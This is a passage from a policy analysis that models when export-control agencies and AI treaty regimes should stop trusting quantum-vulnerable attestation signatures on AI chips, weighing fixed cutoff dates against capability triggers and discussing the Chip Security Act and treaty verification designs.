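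The trigger and the best date have the same expected cost when a equals the time to the best date, which is 3.2 years in the 28% case and 1.6 years in the 49% case. To see why, suppose a is two years and the agency has heard nothing. It can conclude only that nobody had the capability more than two years ago. The chance that somebody has acquired it since is 6.4% in the 28% case, so the agency should go on trusting the signatures. In the 49% case the chance is 12.6%, which is above the 10% limit, so the agency should stop even though it has heard nothing. Under a constant hazard, this chance is the same however many years have passed without news. The trigger is therefore the better rule exactly when a is shorter than the time to the best date, and L doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is longer than both.

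The table varies k and a. The first number in each cell is for the 28% case and the second for the 49% case.

| k | Best date, years ahead | Cost of best date | Trigger, a = 6 months | Trigger, a = 2 years | Trigger, a = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8 / 4.3 | 4.4 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 3.3 / 5.9 |
| 9 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 4.6 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 17.7 |
| 30 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 8.0 / 7.0 | 4.1 / 7.2 | 15 / 27 | 33 / 59 |
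| 99 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 8.4 / 7.2 | 14 / 24 | 51 / 90 | 108 / 195 |

If k is 1, the agency should wait for a 50% chance, which neither case reaches within ten years, so it should never set a date. If k is 99, even a six-month lag is too long, and the agency should stop almost at once. The date depends far more on the judgement about harm than on the choice between the two survey averages, which changes it only by a factor of two.

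Shaw found something similar for encrypted data. In four example systems, the value of the data and how quickly new data replaces old explained 73–91% of the uncertainty in the cost of delay, while the arrival date of a CRQC explained 3–17%. Those shares depend on how widely Shaw let each input vary, and the comparison here likewise depends on the ranges chosen for its inputs.

### If the risk rises over time

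A constant hazard puts too much of the risk in the early years and too little in the later ones. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives high averages of 11% for five years and 31% for ten from the 2023 survey. A constant hazard that reaches 31% in ten years would reach 17% in five. Extended to 15 years, the two cases give 39% and 64%, while the experts in the 2025 survey gave 51% and 70%.

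In the curves Shaw fitted to the 2025 survey, the hazard rises each year. With k still at 9, the best date is mid-2031 on the low averages and late 2028 on the high ones, or 5.5 and 2.7 years from the end of 2025. The break-even lag hardly changes, at 2.7 and 1.5 years. But L now matters. If the chips need checking for only six years, most of that time falls in the safer early period, and the trigger has the lower expected cost for any lag up to 4.5 years on the low averages or 1.8 years on the high ones.

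Other forecasts move the best date further. *Quantum Horizon* gives an 80% range of roughly 2032 to 2060 for the first CRQC. If a tenth of the probability lies before that range, the best date for k = 9 is about 2032. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues put the first plausible window at 2027–2033 without giving probabilities. An agency that treated every day in that window as equally likely would have to stop trusting the signatures in the second half of 2027.

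The formula also gives the k implied by a chosen date. On Shaw's curves, the chance that a CRQC exists before 1 January 2034 is 19–39%, so an agency that picks that date behaves as if a year of forgeable signatures were about 1.6 to 4 times as bad as a year of needless distrust. If it followed Google and stopped trusting the signatures at the end of 2029, its k would be between 5 and 17. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) says nobody had set such an aggressive timeline before Google, but for AI chips it fits a k of 9 quite well.

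*GAUGE* makes a related calculation for NIST's 2035 boundary. Allowing three years for migration, it finds that the boundary leaves an 18% risk for data that must stay secret for 5 years and an 83% risk for data that must stay secret for 30. If the two kinds of error were weighed as they are for chips, 18% would mean a k of about 4.6 and 83% a k of 0.2. The second value is hard to defend because it treats exposing a secret as one-fifth as serious as protecting it too early. The 18% also looks too low as the chance of a CRQC by about 2043, since experts in the 2025 survey put the chance at 51–70% within 15 years, or by about 2040.

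### Who owns the first machine

The survey probabilities are for the first CRQC anywhere, but T counts only CRQCs whose owners would forge chip signatures. If excluding the other owners halves the hazard, the best date doubles to 6.4 years and the break-even lag doubles to 3.1 years.

That seems to favour waiting, but the remaining owners have the most reason to hide their machines. *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* predicts that a state that achieves the capability will guard it closely at first. The lag should be longest when the owner is the party under inspection, because a state that fakes its own chips' answers has to keep both the machine and the chips secret. Flame's forged certificate went unnoticed for 27 months, which is between the break-even lags of 1.6 and 3.2 years. Outsiders published RSA encryption four years after GCHQ discovered it, which is longer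 than both.

An agency doesn't know a in advance. Suppose it either learns of the capability within six months or learns nothing before the last chip retires. With k = 9, the trigger beats the best date only if the chance of learning within six months is above 53% in the 28% case and above 81% in the 49% case. A chance that high seems possible for smugglers who rent time on a commercial machine, because the machine's existence would be public, but it is much less plausible for a rival state.

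Somebody may also have the capability already. If the chance of that is 5% and the hazard after today stays the same, the earlier of the two best dates moves from 1.6 years ahead to 0.8, and the later one from 3.2 to 1.6. If the chance is 10%, the agency should stop trusting the signatures today.

The agency could also stop trusting the signatures on a fixed date or when the trigger fires, whichever comes first. With a constant hazard and a known lag, this is no better than whichever single rule has the lower expected cost. It can help when the lag is uncertain. Suppose the agency is equally likely to learn of the capability after six months or after five years. In the 28% case, the trigger alone costs 5.5 units, and adding a date doesn't reduce that. In the 49% case, the trigger alone costs 9.9 units and the best date alone costs 6.5, while combining the trigger with a date 2.6 years ahead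 costs 6.2. Adding the trigger lets the agency set its date a year later than it would with a date alone, but the date still provides most of the protection.

### What a year of forgeable signatures costs

The harm depends on which key the forger has. If he has a certificate authority's key instead of one chip's, k might be 99 instead of 9. In the 28% case, the best date would then be less than four months away. A list of device keys would keep k near 9, which adds about three years of usable evidence in this example. That is a large benefit from a file the agency could compile from the chips' own certificates.

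A constant k also means that the fifth year of exposure counts as no more harmful than the first. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for spotting a change in a stream of data, describes penalties that grow exponentially with delay, for cases where one failure sets off others. A slow quantum computer could have a similar effect, since its owner can impersonate more chips each year. If the yearly harm starts at k and doubles with each year of exposure, a three-year lag does 3.4 times as much damage as it would if the harm stayed at k, while a six-month lag does 1.2 times as much. Growing harm is therefore a reason to distrust slow triggers in particular.

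The review also covers penalties that level off, as they might under a treaty on AI training. Once a state has used hidden chips to train the forbidden system, further years of forged answers may add little harm. In the extreme case, any successful forgery does its full damage, H units, before anyone can react. Under a constant hazard, the best policy is then to stop today if H is above 30 in the 28% case or 15 in the 49% case, and otherwise never to stop. A trigger can't help because the damage is done before it fires. Real cases probably lie between this extreme and a steady yearly cost, since training takes months.

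The ratio k also depends on the cost of doing without signatures. If inspectors or cameras could replace two thirds of what the attestations provide, a year of needless distrust would cost a third of a unit. That would raise k from 9 to 27 and bring the best dates down to 1.1 and 0.5 years ahead. If one party refuses inspectors and the treaty would collapse without remote checks, distrust has a much higher cost. With k at 3, the best dates are 8.8 and 4.3 years ahead.

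Inspections complicate this argument, because an agency that already makes random visits doesn't depend on signatures alone. If yearly visits would probably reveal a large diversion within about a year, they limit the harm from forgery and shorten a. Cheap inspections can therefore favour an early date if the agency starts them after it stops trusting the signatures, or make a trigger safer if it carries them out from the beginning.

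### Acting on an earlier sign

An agency can shorten *a* by acting on an event that usually happens before forging is possible, such as someone breaking a 160-bit challenge key or building a large error-corrected quantum computer. It then has to accept some false alarms.

Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) sets out the usual form of the problem, which is to minimise the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a version that combines both errors in one sum. If the change happens at time θ and the alarm sounds at time τ, the expected cost is

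P(τ < θ) + c × E[(τ − θ)⁺],

where the plus sign means that only late alarms count towards the delay. This charges a false alarm the same whether it comes a week early or nine years early. For chips the length matters, because the operator in Johor loses another year of proof for every year the alarm is early. At k = 9, an alarm nine months too early does as much harm as one that is a month late. By the earlier estimates, a public break of a 160-bit key would come between seven months and two and a half years before anyone could forge P-384 signatures. Stopping even two and a half years early costs no more than stopping a little over three months late.

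A trigger that sometimes gives false alarms can also cost less than a fixed date, because the fixed date is usually premature too. With k = 9, a strict trigger that never fires falsely but has a lag of three years costs 6.6 units in the 28% case and 11.7 in the 49% case. Acting on an earlier sign might cut the lag to six months but produce a false alarm once every 20 years on average. If the agency never trusts the signatures again after a false alarm, this trigger costs 2.7 and 3.1. Even with a false alarm every five years, it costs 5.2 and 4.8, still below the 6.9 and 6.5 of the best fixed date.

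An agency that could resume trust after a mistake would lose less. Critics discredited the Q-Day Prize result within hours, so a suspension over it might have lasted a few days. But these figures assume that the sign appears. If a state laboratory published nothing, the lag would be no shorter.

Vague signs can still change the probability. Valsorda quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared quantum computing to nuclear fission research, which disappeared from public view between 1939 and 1940. Aaronson called this the clearest warning he could offer in public at the time. Suppose an agency had put the chance that somebody could already forge signatures at 2%, and thought Aaronson four times as likely to give this warning if somebody could than if nobody could. The chance would rise to about 7.5%, still below the 10% at which an agency with k = 9 should stop. A second warning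 of the same strength would raise it to about 25%, but only if the second expert had separate evidence, and experts in a small field mostly hear the same rumours.

If the agency could switch trust on and off at no cost, it would reject signatures whenever this chance was above 1/(1 + k). When stopping is hard to reverse, it should wait for a somewhat higher chance, because next month's evidence may be reassuring. Looking for that evidence also costs money. *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (2020) adds a charge for every observation, so the decision-maker must choose when to look as well as when to stop. In a chip regime, that charge could be the price of sending an inspector to Johor after a rumour instead of waiting for the next scheduled visit.

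## Rules that export controls and treaties could adopt

A single government can weigh these costs and set an export-control rule by itself. The United States may soon have a law that could include such a rule. The Chip Security Act would require companies to show that the advanced AI chips they sell abroad have not been smuggled to places such as China. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) seems to be the latest full text in public.

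Congress had not yet voted on the final defence bill in early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed to include it. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported "minimal changes" to the text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though the wording may differ from June's.

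### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department has one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Timed checks against a trusted landmark server and periodic on-site audits both qualify, as does a trusted American company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls such statements attestations, but they are made by people and don't involve chip signatures.

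The bill doesn't mention cryptographic strength or quantum computers. It calls for "secure" software or firmware in the landmark checks, and Commerce could decide that a forgeable signature isn't secure. The bill doesn't specify when Commerce should make that decision.

If the president signs the bill at the end of 2026, Commerce must report to Congress by late July 2027 and issue its final rule by the end of that year. It must review the mechanisms by the end of 2028 and then once a year for three more years. Each review must examine how easily someone could manipulate the mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to circumvent them at scale. An estimate of the quantum computer needed to forge P-384 signatures would fit in these reviews.

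But the last review would be due at the end of 2031. Shaw's curves put the chance of a CRQC by then at 12–28%, so one is more likely to arrive after the reviews end than before. The reviews are also meant to find ways to enhance the mechanisms, and the bill sets out no procedure for withdrawing trust from one that has failed. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, at least included the question of whether new mechanisms should "replace" some of the existing ones.

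Enhancements could also take a long time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original of May 2025 and finds that the deadlines have grown from 180 days to a year for the first requirement and from one year to two for the first review. Commerce may then take two more years to require whatever the review recommends, and the word "may" has replaced "shall". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Huizenga's text has the same deadlines. If the first review recommended post-quantum device keys, companies could go on exporting chips without them until the end of 2030, and a chip sold on the last day would run until about 2036. The bill also states that it doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and a new device key might need such changes.

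The mechanisms apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so they would seem not to cover an H100 already in Johor unless somebody resold it. A separate power partly fills this gap by letting Commerce verify the location of any covered chip that has left the country, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs from the chip's designer. That information could include every chip's public device key, which would let the agency reject invented chips by checking them against a list. Keeping the record is optional, but Rehman thinks it should be compulsory because it could also help verify a treaty later.

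### Where a date or a trigger could go

An export licence is the simplest place for a date. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), treats the new mechanisms as requirements for obtaining or keeping a licence. A licence for the H100 could therefore state that the chip's signed answers count as proof until 31 December 2033 and that the operator must admit auditors after that. The operator in Johor would know the terms before buying the chip, so ending trust in its signatures early would be much less unfair. The same licence can include a trigger based on a demonstrated capability, because Commerce can already revise or suspend US export licences without notice.

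Commerce could also set a general standard instead of a date, such as accepting a signature only while NIST approves its algorithm. NIST's 2035 cut-off would then apply to chips too, without anyone having considered whether it suits them. NIST set its timetable for systems whose owners can install a better algorithm, which the operator in Johor can't do. By the calculation in the previous section, choosing the end of 2035 means treating a year of forgeable signatures as between 1 and 2.6 times as bad as a year of needless distrust.

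A capability trigger fits naturally into a yearly review. Officials could recalculate how large a quantum computer forgery requires, compare that with the best one known, and decide whether to trust the signatures for another year. They might get into the habit of postponing the cutoff, so the rule could make trust lapse each year unless the Commerce Department renews it, which would require officials to justify each renewal.

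All of these rules need a fallback for when signatures are no longer trusted. CBO expects the Act to require ten more full-time employees at Commerce, mainly to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That is too few to inspect the world's data centres as well. Companies would do most of the audits, which the bill requires only to be "periodic". Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can hide incriminating things first. The operator could also bring diverted chips back for the day. This matters less while signed answers arrive every week, but once the agency rejects them, a predictable audit may be its only evidence.

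Nvidia has started tracking chips before any law requires it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company will require foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, to install its Fleet Intelligence software so that they can prove to US government auditors where their chips are. The software supports the H100's generation but adds cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An agency would need another service to get a signed answer from an H100.

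Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. If Commerce relied on that service, Nvidia would have to apply the cut-off, and persuading it to do so would add to the response time. Nvidia could program a fixed date into the service years ahead. The company also plans to inspect chips after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though it hasn't disclosed how it will enforce its requirements.

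### Acting on secret evidence

An export-control trigger can use evidence that no treaty partner would accept, such as a report from a single spy, because a government acting alone doesn't need to convince anyone else that forgery has become possible. If the NSA learned in 2030 that a rival state could derive P-384 keys, Commerce could order audits in Malaysia the next day. Huizenga's text allows classified annexes to the reports to Congress and applies a section of existing export law that exempts such decisions from most public rulemaking procedures and court review.

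This shortens only the part of the detection lag that comes after the government finds out that someone can forge the signatures. Intelligence services can miss such a capability. Germany's failed to establish that the Allies had broken Enigma, and Germany used it until the end of the war.

If the Commerce Department suddenly rejected every elliptic-curve signature, the owner of a secret quantum computer would guess that the secret had leaked. Commerce would need a cover story, like the reconnaissance flights the Allies sent over convoys they had already located by breaking codes. A change at a scheduled yearly review would attract less attention. Commerce could also leave the rule alone and send more inspectors to the data centers it suspected, which works best if inspections are already frequent and random.

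The right rule also depends on who is likely to forge signatures. An ordinary smuggler would have to rent time on a commercial quantum computer, and its owner could probably recognise the job. The lookup tables in Shor's algorithm consist of points on the curve under attack, so a customer could not easily hide that he is attacking P-384, though he might hide whose key he is after. The delay before detection should therefore be short, and a rule triggered by a demonstrated capability works well.

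A state with a secret machine could forge answers for smugglers who bring it chips, and the lag could last for years. The two kinds of customer may be hard to tell apart. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset. The US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in November.

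Under Huizenga's text, Commerce may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could set an early date by default and a later one for operators it had good reason to trust, such as an American cloud company with its own staff on site. Setting an early date only for suspicious operators would not have covered Megaspeed while the company looked like a good customer.

### When the forger is a party to the treaty

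Under a treaty on AI development, the states that have to prove where their chips are may also be the first to own a quantum computer that can forge the chips' signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), like Scher and Thiergart's work, proposes ways to verify such a treaty, and describes six that are largely independent of each other. One relies on the chips' own security features. The others rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, or on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers.

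If the chips' signatures became forgeable, a treaty that used all six would lose only one. The monitoring devices would be new hardware, so the parties could give them post-quantum keys from the start. But neither proposal seems to specify when the parties should stop trusting the older signatures. No published treaty text for AI chips appears to contain a fixed date or a capability trigger.

A capability trigger in a treaty between rivals requires either an admission from the quantum computer's owner or intelligence that the other side accepts. Disputes over such intelligence can last years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its sources, and the two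 countries were still arguing when it left the treaty in August 2019. The existence of a quantum computer in an ordinary building would be harder to prove than a missile test, which satellites and radar can track, and a five-year dispute would take up most of an H100's working life.

A party might also falsely claim that P-384 has been broken. If the treaty lets a state stop answering challenges once P-384 is no longer secure, a state that wants to train a forbidden AI system could announce that its rival has a secret quantum computer that can break it. The state could then refuse to reveal its sources and stop answering challenges, and the rival couldn't prove that it has no such computer.

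The treaty can remove most of the incentive to falsely allege a break by keeping the accusing party bound by its own obligations. That party could reject signatures, but its own chips would still have to answer every challenge, and it would have to admit as many inspectors as it sent. A cheating state that made a false allegation would therefore face more inspections. It would also get to see inside its rival's data centres, which could be very useful to a state with fewer secrets of its own. Limiting what inspectors may see would reduce that advantage, and they only need to count chips and check their identities.

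An inspection quota is better still, because no party has to allege anything. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Under a similar quota for data centres, a state that learned from a spy that its rival had a quantum computer able to forge signatures could inspect data centres where signatures were the only proof, without explaining why.

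The parties could also adopt a one-sided trigger, which lets one state stop trusting signatures while the other continues. If China can forge P-384 signatures and the United States can't, American inspectors should stop trusting answers from Chinese data centres, but China can safely keep trusting American ones. A mutual trigger, which makes both sides stop at once, would discard good evidence from American data centres. It would also discourage China from admitting its capability, though China has little reason to admit it under a one-sided trigger either. A mutual trigger makes more sense when a company announces a quantum computer that can forge signatures and either state might be able to use it.

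A fixed date avoids these arguments because both parties know when it arrives and neither has to accuse the other, but it can still slip. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their stockpiles by April 2007 and allowed an extension of up to five years. The United States finished in July 2023. As the date for elliptic-curve signatures approached, both parties might find inspectors expensive and embarrassing and agree to wait a little longer, and a party that secretly had a quantum computer that could forge the signatures would welcome the delay.

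A rival might have trouble telling why a state is pressing for an early date. The state may fear the rival's quantum programme, or it may have succeeded with its own and now know how close others could be. A state that wants to hide such a success has a reason not to press for an early date at all.

### Combining the rules

A regime can combine the two rules. The simplest way is to set a final date for trusting the signatures, which a demonstrated capability can bring forward but never postpone. The calculation in the previous section shows that this mainly helps when nobody knows how long the detection lag will be, which is usually the case.

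The regime can also reduce its reliance on signatures in steps. At first, the agency accepts a signed answer as sufficient proof that an H100 is in Johor. Later, it accepts the answer only if other evidence, such as camera footage or a visit within the past year, confirms it. Finally, it stops counting the answer as evidence. The agency should still keep sending challenges, because a chip that stops answering needs an explanation whether or not anyone can forge signatures.

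The table below tests these rules on three invented futures. The regime runs until the start of 2038, and its last date is 1 January 2034. In two of them, somebody has a quantum computer that can forge signatures from the start of 2030. If the machine is announced, the agency needs six months to stop trusting signatures, and if it is secret, the agency never finds out. The fifth row assumes somebody publicly breaks a 160-bit challenge key one year before an announced machine can forge signatures.

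| Rule | Machine announced in 2030 | Secret machine in 2030 | No machine before 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | Forgeable answers accepted for 4 years | Forgeable answers accepted for 4 years | Sound answers rejected for 4 years |
| Trigger only | Forgeable answers accepted for 6 months | Forgeable answers accepted for 8 years | No error |
| Trigger with a last date | Forgeable answers accepted for 6 months | Forgeable answers accepted for 4 years | Sound answers rejected for 4 years |
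| The same, with signatures only supporting other evidence from 2031 | Forgeable answers accepted for 6 months | Forgeable answers accepted alone for 1 year and as support for 3 | Sound answers need support for 3 years and are rejected for 4 |
| Trigger with a last date, acting on a broken 160-bit key | Sound answers rejected for 6 months | Forgeable answers accepted for 4 years | Sound answers rejected for 4 years |

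Adding a final date to the trigger halves the exposure to a secret machine, but it gives up four years of good evidence if no machine arrives. Of the changes in the table, only the 2031 step reduces the harm from a secret machine without moving the final date earlier. It also spreads the expense, because the agency can recruit inspectors over three years instead of needing them all on the first day of 2034. The challenge key helps only with builders who publish.

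#### Chains before single chips

A regime can stop trusting certificate chains well before it stops trusting the chips themselves. From 2028, for example, the agency could accept only device keys on its own list, and add a new chip after an inspector had seen it at the factory or on delivery. If no quantum computer arrived before 2038, the agency would still have been able to use every genuine response from listed chips, and its only extra work would have been registration. If someone secretly built a quantum computer by 2030, they would have to derive each device key separately, since forging a certificate would not put a new key on the list.

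The agency's list of genuine chips doesn't protect against forgeries by a quantum computer that exists before the agency compiles it, unless inspectors see the chips in person. Inspectors would have to do this under a treaty anyway, because China has no reason to accept an American company's list, and the United States would be equally wary of one from Huawei.

#### Dates for each generation

Signatures from a 2023 H100 and a 2027 chip become forgeable on the same day if both use P-384, so age alone is not a reason to retire the older chip first. The older chip also does less computing, so a forger gains less by hiding it. By that reasoning, the newer chip should have the earlier cutoff date. The argument is stronger when one key signs for a whole rack, because a forger who derives that key can hide dozens of processors at once.

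Separate cut-off dates make more sense when the chip generations have different keys. A generation with post-quantum device keys would need no cut-off date for this threat, which would encourage buyers to prefer it and chipmakers to introduce it sooner. For older generations, the regime could promise to accept each chip's signatures for six years after its sale, but not beyond a common cut-off date. If that date were in 2034, a buyer in 2026 would get the full six years, and a buyer in 2030 would know to expect at most four.

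#### Thresholds that update themselves

A trigger based on machine size goes out of date as circuit designs improve. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could correct the number at each review for as long as the reviews continued. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on each correction, and the party with the machine could object. The treaty could avoid that negotiation by setting the threshold with a formula, such as half the logical qubits in the smallest published circuit that could break P-384 within a year. The design by Luo and colleagues would put the threshold at about 600 logical qubits today, and it would fall automatically when somebody published a smaller design. The formula would also have to cover error rates and run length. The parties could still disagree about whether a published design works, but mathematicians can check that.

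### Who decides that forging is possible?

For American export controls, the Commerce Secretary could decide when to stop trusting the signatures, after consulting the NSA and NIST. DARPA's benchmarking programme might supply the technical judgement. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version of the defence bill, passed in July, would make the Pentagon base a policy for buying quantum computers on that programme. The final law could contain both a requirement to track AI chips and a way of judging quantum computers, without connecting them. Another sentence in the law could require the programme's reviewers to tell Commerce when a machine comes near the size needed to forge P-384 signatures.

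The parties to a treaty could generate a P-384 challenge key from a hash of the treaty's text on the day they sign it. If anyone published the matching private key, distrust of the chip signatures could take effect within a few days without a further decision by the parties.

If a treaty stops trusting signatures once a quantum computer can forge them, someone has to judge whether a machine can do so. When the treaty has only two parties, requiring a majority lets the forger block the decision, because each side has one vote. The parties could appoint a panel with members from each side and enough members from other countries to decide a split vote. This panel could assess a published machine quite well, but neither side would show it secret intelligence, so it couldn't settle the most important case, a machine kept secret.

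Larger treaties offer two models for the vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an on-site inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, so 11 members are enough to prevent a block.

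The second model suits a first suspension of trust, because a state and its friends couldn't easily block it. If trust returned automatically after, say, 90 days unless the council confirmed the finding, a mistake would lead only to some extra inspections. The chips would keep answering during the suspension, so the agency could still count those answers if the claim turned out to be as weak as the Q-Day Prize result. Ending trust permanently could then require an ordinary majority, with more time to examine the evidence.

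Postponing the last date should be much harder than bringing it forward. If postponement requires every party's consent, a party that suspects someone has a secret quantum computer can keep the date in place by refusing, without having to prove its suspicion. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar default. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as unlawful. Similarly, a party that wanted to postpone the last date may refuse to admit the inspectors who are supposed to replace the signatures, even if the treaty requires it to. The parties should therefore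 have at least a few inspectors working in each other's data centres before that date.
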